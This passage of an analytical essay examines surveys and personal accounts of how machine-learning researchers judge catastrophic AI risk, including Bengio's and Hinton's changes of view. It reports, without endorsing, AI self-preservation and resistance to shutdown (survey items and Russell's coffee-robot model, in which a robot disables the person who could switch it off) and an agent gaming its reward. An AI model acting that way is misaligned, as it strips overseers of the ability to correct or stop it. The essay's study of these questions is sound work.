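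Each group had only about 20 people, and Gates warns that the comparisons between fields were chaotic. Familiarity could explain the difference, since reinforcement learning researchers were more likely to have heard of AI safety. They have also watched their systems find absurd ways to earn rewards. In the talk, Gates gave the example of an AI that learned to steer a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. People who have seen this happen may find the first argument obvious, even though it is a more direct criticism of their work than of anyone else's.

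### What Field's experts knew

Field wanted to know whether sceptics had encountered the ideas behind the risk arguments. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% took part. He recruited most of the participating safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work.

Each participant rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. Four of the terms came from ordinary machine learning. The other four came from AI safety:

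- the alignment problem
- scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors
- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed

The paper's results show that at least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, not 21% as its abstract states. The 21% are those who knew the idea well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Most were still unfamiliar with it, as the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The share who had heard of it is therefore higher than 37% if any of that 63% knew the name.

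A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", a standard term in machine learning theory for choosing the model with the smallest errors on its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their daily work.

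### Tools and agents

Field's participants also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He had the AI model Claude pull out the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's transcripts, then turned the top nine into statements. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the percentage of all participants who agreed before the reading, and the average rating in each group.

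| Statement, shortened | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
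| We can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time and slows progress | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who expected AIs to be tools without goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that they could always switch an AI off. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective expected AIs to have self-preservation drives and wanted researchers to be concerned. They also knew more safety terms and preferred to wait longer for AGI. These are correlations between answers, so an expert can hold views from both perspectives. At least a fifth of the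 participants must have said both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University whom Gates had also interviewed, states the tool view in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025): "Programs are not in charge, they're programs". Unfamiliarity with the risk arguments is unlikely to explain his view, since he had discussed superintelligence with a blogger eight years earlier (jefftk, *Conversation with Michael Littman*, 2017). He thought then that human-level AI would probably come but was very far off.

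Safety researchers and academics differed little on whether AI would develop self-preservation drives, but greatly on whether people could turn it off. Many academics therefore seem to accept that a machine might resist being turned off but doubt that it would succeed, which resembles LeCun's objection about the coffee robot. Industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as one might expect if money affected their judgment, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

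### Whether knowledge makes people worry

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Part of even that may come from a handful of people. The averages for safety researchers in the table are all exact sevenths, apart from rounding, so they probably represent seven participants. Those seven were far more worried than everyone else, by about 1.4 standard deviations. Suppose they also knew the term better by 1.5 standard deviations, which seems plausible for people who work on the subject. If they were 7 out of 86 participants, the number that best fits Field's percentages, these gaps alone would produce a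 correlation of about

−(7/86) × (79/86) × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ −0.16,

even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. The paper does not give the correlation without the safety researchers.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have a reason to read about it and people who find the subject silly or unpleasant do not. A survey that measures knowledge and beliefs at the same time cannot separate these possibilities, so Field also ran an experiment.

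### The reading experiment

A computer assigned each participant at random to one of four texts, which took less than five minutes to read:

- an excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine" by Russell, which summarises the case for worrying about alignment
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a general warning about technology that is mostly about other inventions
- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future
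- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which avoids AGI and extinction and served as the comparison

The participants then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Russell's text got the best reception, but it did not clearly change more minds than the magazine article.

Some of the readers were rude. One wrote that the text's predictions smelled of "the same bullshit thinking" as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and another dismissed "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A third said that anyone with "a scientific brain" would know better than to extend a trend from a graph. But that reader also gave a reason, noting that if Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) continued forever, transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows.

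The result counts only weakly against unfamiliarity as an explanation. If people's estimates were low because they didn't know the arguments, informing them should have raised those estimates. Field remarks that people may be defensive and also find it hard to update their beliefs. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing final ratings would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still miss a shift of a quarter of a point. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test, because few people change their view of humanity's future that quickly, even when the subject has nothing to do with their jobs.

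Two differences between the studies may help explain the contrast with Gates's 51%. A researcher who spends most of an hour with an interviewer can raise a doubt, get an answer and raise another, whereas a reader gets no reply to an objection the text does not address. Gates also asked people whether they had been affected, while Field measured whether participants' answers changed, and people can sincerely report an effect that would hardly show up on a five-point scale.

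### The missing measurement

Both studies support unfamiliarity as part of the explanation. Gates's also gives some support to the demand for experiments, because some researchers said they wanted to see the danger in current systems before working on it. There is much less evidence about defensiveness, since neither Gates nor Field measured identity threat. They did not ask how much being an ML researcher mattered to people, or whether the arguments felt like an accusation. Interviews with people who are already worried cannot provide this evidence either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the field's strategy, in which the interviewer avoided the details of technical and philosophical arguments.

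Field could have run a test like the one Nauroth and colleagues ran on gamers. He would have asked his participants beforehand how important their profession was to them, then compared their reactions to Russell's text and the WIRED article. He would have needed several times as many participants to detect an effect of the same size.

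## Researchers who changed their minds

Some researchers came to take the danger seriously and later explained how. Their views changed over a much longer period than Gates's interviews or Field's reading experiment could cover. Bengio gave the most detailed account in an essay published in August 2023. He had known the arguments for years before they worried him, so his earlier lack of concern can't have been due to unfamiliarity with them.

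### Bengio's account

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and spent most of it looking for the principles behind intelligence. His systems fell so far short of human abilities that he gave no thought to how people might misuse them. When companies adopted the technology in the 2010s, he started to think about its effects on society, mainly the benefits. He worked on drug discovery and climate change, and he helped start the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration, a statement on responsible AI.

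He then read a draft of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood the argument about misalignment intellectually, but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He continued to feel good about his work. He thought AI research was still doing more good than harm, and that a few adjustments, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, would keep it that way. Human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and he expected society to benefit greatly long before it arrived. It would probably also work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance.

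When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. The system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it usually produced at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 was better, although its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning he thought they lacked. If they were already acquiring it, human-level AI was much closer than he had supposed. He now estimated that it was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

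Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this hard to accept because it meant questioning the value of his work and "our own sense of value". He told Time that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

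### What Bengio wrote in 2019

Bengio's essay relies on his memory, but his views in 2019 are on record in a Facebook debate. The debate followed *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article from that September in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve (LeCun, 2019). A forum user preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

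Bengio acted as a kind of moderator, asking LeCun to answer Russell and summarising both sides' arguments. He was not sure that people could solve misalignment, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He was also concerned that one stupid or greedy person might unleash a dangerous AI, a danger the others had hardly discussed. He wrote that this would not even require superintelligence.

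In 2023 Bengio remembered "looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe, but in 2019 he had discussed both in front of his colleagues and asked for more research. He seems to have been too hard on his former self, at least about what he was willing to think about. He did not, however, change his own work. He also wrote in 2019 that machines capable of causing a catastrophe would not exist any time soon, so he did not make up that reason later.

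### Hinton's change of view

Hinton also accepted part of the argument long before it alarmed him. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him talking to Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He added that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

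Geoffrey Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan, but he changed his mind in 2023. In an interview reposted by the blogger paserbyp (2023), he explained that large language models seemed to know about a thousand times as much as a person, even though they had roughly a trillion connections and the brain has a hundred trillion. He concluded that backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, might be a better way of learning than the brain's. He also pointed out that digital copies of a system can pool what they learn.

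Some of Hinton's evidence was simpler. He told GPT-4 that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. It told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that ChatGPT also astonished him by explaining a pun he had made about Fox News. By the time of Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he was saying that people would have no chance of keeping control if the machines wanted it.

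Hinton's remarks about regret are less consistent. Fortune (2023) reported in May that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In the interview reposted by paserbyp, he complained that a New York Times reporter had pressed him hard to express regret until he conceded that he might have "slight regrets". He thought it had been perfectly reasonable to study neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s. That autumn, Rothman wrote that Hinton had no regrets and had sent one journalist a link to Edith Piaf singing "Non, je ne regrette rien". But in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from December 2024, he said he wished he had worried sooner. He had always thought that superintelligence was far off and that worrying about it could wait.

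Hinton could believe that he made sensible decisions and also wish he had known more without contradicting himself. His excuse that somebody else would have done the work is an example of moral disengagement, and his remark about the sweetness of discovery may be another. He does not play down the danger in either remark, so they do not support the claim that he underestimated the risk to protect himself.

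### Motive or evidence

Russell's argument is conditional, and a person can accept it calmly if they think its conditions are remote. Bengio accepted it years before he felt concerned, which looks defensive but may not have been. In his own formula for the probability of catastrophe, A is the statement that people will know how to build affordable superhuman AI within ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher puts A at 2%, the chance of a catastrophic goal or dangerous misalignment at 44%, and the chance that existing defences fail at 60%. The total is about 0.5%. If she raises A to 50% after seeing ChatGPT, the total rises to about 13%, although her opinion of Russell's argument has not changed.

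Several other details suggest that evidence changed Bengio's mind. He changed his position within months of seeing systems that surprised him with their progress on the ability he had thought was missing. He had argued in his papers that neural networks needed further ingredients to reason, so he had a scientific position to defend as well as a reputation. The threat to his self-image was presumably greater in 2023 than in 2019, because the danger now seemed close and his work had contributed to it. If self-protection had been the main influence on his beliefs, he should have resisted harder.

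On the other hand, a small risk of extinction is still serious. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone who had absorbed that might have changed his research in 2019, even if he thought the danger was decades away. Bengio's account of continuing to feel good about his work fits the defensiveness hypothesis. But most people don't reorganise their lives around remote disasters, even ones that have nothing to do with their jobs.

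Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for failures, and he changed his mind even though he found some. That reaction is ambiguous too, because people often search for flaws in evidence they dislike, but competent researchers also test new systems this way.

Bengio may also have trusted his colleagues too much. Krueger once did the same, although he knew the argument about instrumental convergence before deep learning took off in 2012. Bengio describes his own reassuring arguments as common in the field. If many researchers are calm partly because their colleagues are, the whole field can underestimate a danger even if no one is protecting their self-image.

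Strong enough evidence should eventually persuade both defensive and impartial researchers, so Bengio's change of mind is only weak evidence of which he was. Defensiveness would have delayed the change. His essay doesn't mention GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so readers cannot tell whether he dismissed an earlier warning. Even if he did, attributing that to defensiveness would require comparing him with researchers who knew as much and had less to lose.

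### LeCun saw the same chatbots

LeCun had heard Russell's argument too, and he denied misunderstanding it. Russell presented it in the Facebook debate as a small mathematical model. A robot scores 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off first. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it can press a button that disables the person, its expected score rises to 1, so it presses the button.

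In this model, LeCun's usual reply about safeguards amounts to adding a penalty. If the robot loses 100 points for disabling a person, pressing the button gives it a score of −99. LeCun pointed out that cars would be lethal without brakes, but manufacturers fit them. He added that engineers could change the objective when problems appeared, and that a specialised machine could defeat one that went wrong. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such conditions for engineers to write them all down, and that companies would rush to make money.

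LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell took it as proof that a company full of clever engineers had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people would get the chance to correct a wrong objective in a more capable machine.

Four years later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, LeCun told Rothman, "I'm not scared of A.I." He thought AI was nowhere near matching a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, or any cat that jumps from one piece of furniture to another. He expected physical intuition to be the big challenge of the next decade. Bengio had been waiting for deliberate reasoning, so a chatbot that seemed to reason was important evidence to him, while LeCun thought it left the harder problem almost untouched. Two unbiased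 people could have reacted this differently to the same chatbots because they had different theories of intelligence.

LeCun may also have been defensive. In 2019 he complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, where Russell said that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". Conceding an argument would be harder after that, even if one's profession were not under threat. But LeCun had given technical reasons for his position and kept to them.

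### How far to trust such stories

Hinton told Rothman that people make up their memories, and that telling the truth is "just making it up correctly". His example was John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew that tapes of them existed. Dean confused who had said what but got the gist right. Hinton's theory also applies to his own account of changing his mind. He and Bengio are probably right that they became much more worried in 2023, but they may be less reliable about why it took them so long, and no recording could verify their reasons.

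Bengio's account has also become harsher. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved. In 2023 he had given more space to his technical reasons. He does not mention learning anything new about his motives since then, and he had a reason to stress self-deception because he was asking employees of frontier laboratories to consider leaving. He also says that he used to assume others would fix the problem in time, which matches what he wrote in 2019. Still, the 2026 piece is weaker evidence of his motives than the 2023 essay, and weaker evidence of his beliefs than the Facebook debate.

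A story about overcoming denial makes the person who tells it look honest and brave. Admitting bias is embarrassing, which is a reason to believe Bengio, but by 2023 the admission discredited only opinions he had given up. Hinton's claim that nobody could have foreseen the present danger is flattering in a different way, because it clears him of blame.

Journalists made both stories more dramatic. The BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had resigned from Google specifically to share his concerns. He later told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely.

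Famous people who change their minds get magazine profiles, and the laboratory employees who resigned with warnings in 2026 also got attention. A researcher who reads Russell, thinks about the argument for a month and remains unworried usually gets no attention. Those who go public may also be unusual. Hinton told the Nobel interviewer that being an unbeliever at a Christian school had helped him persist with neural networks when almost everyone in computer science thought they were nonsense. The reaction of someone so used to disagreeing with his colleagues is weak evidence of how an ordinary researcher would react.

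Bengio and Hinton did not reach their views entirely independently. They had been close colleagues for decades and were reacting to the same chatbots, and Bengio's essay relies on an argument about digital hardware from a talk that Hinton gave in May 2023. Bengio told Time that they had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other, which may be true of when they first became alarmed.

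People who become less worried tell similar stories. In the forum post *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a writer whose fields are mathematics and computer science partly attributes an earlier belief in AI risk to a wish for meaning. Skills in those fields already offered wealth, fun, respect and power, so "the only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance". The writer also found that no argument for AI risk remained convincing when restated without its usual vocabulary. If Bengio's confession is evidence against the sceptics, then this post is also evidence against people who worry about AI risk.

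Bengio warned in 2023 that confirmation bias and self-serving bias could affect both sides of the debate. He thought that being certain of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction were equally incompatible with an open mind. He compared the disagreement to the way machine learning models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about cases the data do not settle. He also noted that the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had disagreed about what caution required.

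Yoshua Bengio's motives have changed since 2019. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI, and by his account Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. In 2023 he wrote that he often thought about his young grandchild, which might make the danger feel larger. But he wrote too that on some days he wished he could brush such thoughts away.

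## Which researchers worry about catastrophe

Bengio and Hinton are two famous members of a very large field, and most of their colleagues have published nothing about their fears. Two large surveys seem to contradict each other about how many ML researchers dismiss catastrophic risk. In one, the typical researcher put the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In the other, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

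### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2025, describes the 2023 survey. Each person got one of three similar questions about extinction, chosen at random. Half of those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" said 5% or more. The median was also 5% for the version that added a limit of 100 years.

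A third version of the question specified that the outcome resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The means were higher than the medians, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

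Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

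In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories and put 3.4% of the answers under existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. Besides ML researchers, the sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

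| | Berkeley survey | London survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | Authors of AI preprints from 2020 to early 2024 |
| Invitations | About 18,500 that arrived | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 analysed |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| What it measured | Probability of extinction or something similar | The single greatest worry |

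One person can give both answers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity, and is almost certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election. The Berkeley team would record her 5%. In the London survey she would write "fake videos", and the London team would count her among the 97% who named something other than existential risk. In the Berkeley survey, about 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 86% of those asked thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Unless the randomly assigned groups differed a lot, at least four in ten respondents held both views.

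The London figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team put another 4.0% of answers under "alignment and control", 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% under disempowerment. Adding existential risk brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of mass death, for example from engineered viruses. The 3% is a fair count of people whose greatest worry is clearly extinction or rogue AI, but it leaves out many who worry about catastrophe.

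It is less clear whether people who put the risk of extinction at 5% mean it, since a risk that large ought to trouble them more than faked videos. Perhaps, like Bengio in 2019, they accept the risk but have not absorbed it. But people seldom rank their worries by expected deaths. Someone who thinks nuclear war is quite possible may still worry more about the rent, even with no professional identity to protect, so the researchers' priorities need not be a sign of defensiveness.

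### The quarrel over the numbers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined the Berkeley team's invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk. Tim van Erven, an ML researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

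Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question with five outcomes, but the three questions about extinction did not include it, and their medians were at least as high. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Only the version about losing control hinted at how extinction might happen, and its median was different. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk.

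Small changes in wording can greatly change estimates of risk. Grace and her colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the experimenters first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5% into about one in 20 million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that somebody who meant a tiny number would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or higher estimates. These are good replies, but a busy person may still type 5 to mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out". An answer of 5% is better evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously than of how likely they think it is.

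O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the Berkeley questions, because asking researchers to predict the odds of extinction reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much their views vary. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace faults the London survey for its low response rate and for not making clear how the team chose whom to invite. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey, and the answers they analysed came from only 4.3% of those invited. The Berkeley survey had a response rate of 15%, which is ordinary for a survey of its size but still left out most of the field.

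Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of the people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers strangers' requests for more work, and she suspected that busy senior people would be missing. This is a serious gap for testing the defensiveness hypothesis, because the people with the most invested in AI were among the least likely to answer.

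The 5% median probably isn't the result of worried researchers being more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when asked about extinction. AI Impacts also reports that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. Sceptics like Dietterich could still be missing from the sample. Of the 12 people who explained why they had refused the 2024 survey, two gave reasons connected with their opinions about AI. Even if every researcher who didn't respond put the risk at zero, about one in twelve of those who received an invitation would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

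Some critics are suspicious of the Berkeley team's funding because Open Philanthropy, which has supported effective altruism and campaigns about existential risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. The London team also has commitments, since its members work on responsible innovation, and in their paper they tell policymakers to concentrate on present concerns "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team asked questions that suited its view of the debate, but neither had to distort the answers to reach its headline finding.

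### How much dismissal there is

Most researchers do not dismiss the danger outright. In the Berkeley survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% ruled out an extremely bad one. Among respondents who read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Gates heard something similar from researchers who accepted the argument but chose not to work on the problem.

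The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome has also been stable, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The researchers surveyed answered in private, and the question had no deadline. In 2016 the AI100 panel, which was looking only as far as 2030, told the public that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. This contrast is what one would expect if the field's representatives were protecting its reputation, but the different time frames could also explain it.

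ChatGPT alarmed the Turing Award winners Bengio and Hinton, but not the field as a whole. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. These answers are consistent, because a person can expect such machines sooner without thinking them more dangerous.

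Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023. That year, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which gives AI Impacts' results for 2024, describes researchers' expectations in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The samples and questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

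Researchers in 2023 also badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. They expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three years. People who expect slow progress will see the danger as less urgent. The mistake does not look self-serving, since it made the researchers' own field seem less impressive than it was.

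Dismissal is easier to see in researchers' views of other people's fears. In the Berkeley survey, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Probably at least one in eight respondents held this view and also gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. These respondents may look down on outsiders, or they may think the public fears film robots when the real danger is something else. In London, "public understanding of AI" (5.4%) and hype (5.1%) were more common answers than existential risk.

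Nearly a quarter of the London answers were about how people use AI, including malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. In these answers, the fault lies with users rather than with the researchers who build the systems. But two thirds of the same sample agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, so most were not trying to avoid blame altogether.

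### Comparing groups of researchers

If researchers play down the danger to protect themselves, those with more to protect should give lower estimates. Company employees are an obvious group to check, although a low estimate from them could be due to money as well as professional identity. In the Berkeley survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the London team, also found that about the same share of each group named existential risk.

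Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They also gave somewhat higher probabilities to good outcomes in the Berkeley survey. In London, 7% of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of university researchers, and almost none mentioned the environment. Company researchers seem to have less patience with worried outsiders, but they do not seem to think the danger is lower. Similarly, in the experiment on gamers, praise for gamers changed what they posted in public but not how they rated the research. However, the response rate in industry was low, so the calmest employees may not have answered.

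Researchers' expectations about advanced AI had little to do with how often they had been cited or how long their careers had been. If many veterans were defensive, or had learned from past false alarms to ignore new warnings, we would expect them to be noticeably less worried than newcomers, and they were not.

People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Perhaps people unfamiliar with the subject worry less about it, or perhaps people who are already worried keep thinking about it. One table in the paper shows a much bigger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of the others giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That table must contain an error, because another table gives the first group a median of 5% for the same outcome.

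In the London survey, the main disagreement seems to be over what AI will be able to do. Of the respondents, 51% thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among believers, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of non-believers. Non-believers were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Believers were also keener to develop AI as quickly as possible, so the same belief can make people both more afraid and more enthusiastic.

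Russell would say that denying such machines are possible is itself a defence against the danger. That might be true of some non-believers, but it does not fit very well with their concern about hype. A researcher trying to protect the field's prestige would be unlikely to complain that people overrate its products, unless she feared another AI winter.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%, twice the figure for those who took theirs in North America or Europe. They also expected machines that could do every task to arrive 11 years sooner, and thought extremely good outcomes more likely. Women were less likely than men to expect extremely good or extremely bad outcomes. In London, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of men.

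Another test is whether researchers give more weight to benefits than to risks. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate the risks and benefits of possible developments, ranging from AI that creates jobs to AI that considers humans a threat. They then compared how strongly these ratings were related to people's overall opinion of each development. Risk had half the weight of benefit for the public, and a third of the weight of benefit for the experts.

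The defensiveness hypothesis predicts a result in this direction, but the same result would occur if people who care a lot about the benefits of technology were more likely to become AI researchers. Giving risk less weight in an overall opinion is also different from demanding better evidence for it, which is the double standard that would suggest defensiveness.

Neither large survey measured how much people's profession mattered to them. The Berkeley survey came closest when it asked some researchers to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. The most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. People most often skipped the question about when machines could replace AI researchers, though about 90% of those who saw it answered. Researchers may be proud of their work, or they may know the difficult parts of their own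 job better than the difficult parts of a nurse's.

### The certainty trough

The London team interprets its results using the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance. He compared how sure people were about a technology with how far they stood from the work of testing and designing it. The people who do that work have doubts because they have seen the awkward results and know which assumptions are shaky. Committed users one step away, such as managers whose programme depends on the technology, hear the conclusions without the difficulties and are the most confident. People further off, who distrust the whole programme or prefer a rival one, have strong doubts. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance.

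O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI fits a saying among sociologists, "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. Their evidence for this is weak because they did not ask how sure anyone was. They found a great variety of worries, but people with firm opinions can also worry about different things.

The London team compared the researchers with the British public, which is not enchanted with AI. In earlier polls, 36% of the public did not believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of the researchers. On the use of published text and images to train AI, 25% of the public did not know what to think, compared with 5% of the researchers. This is consistent with MacKenzie's view, since he would expect doubt among outsiders. But testing for a trough requires surveying the people in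 the middle, such as executives who have staked their companies on AI, and the team did not survey them separately.

The certainty trough is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because it predicts who will be sure of themselves but not which side they will take. Someone who doubts that a missile is accurate thinks less of the missile, whereas someone who is uncertain about AI may feel calmer because they doubt it will ever be powerful, or worse because they doubt people can control it.

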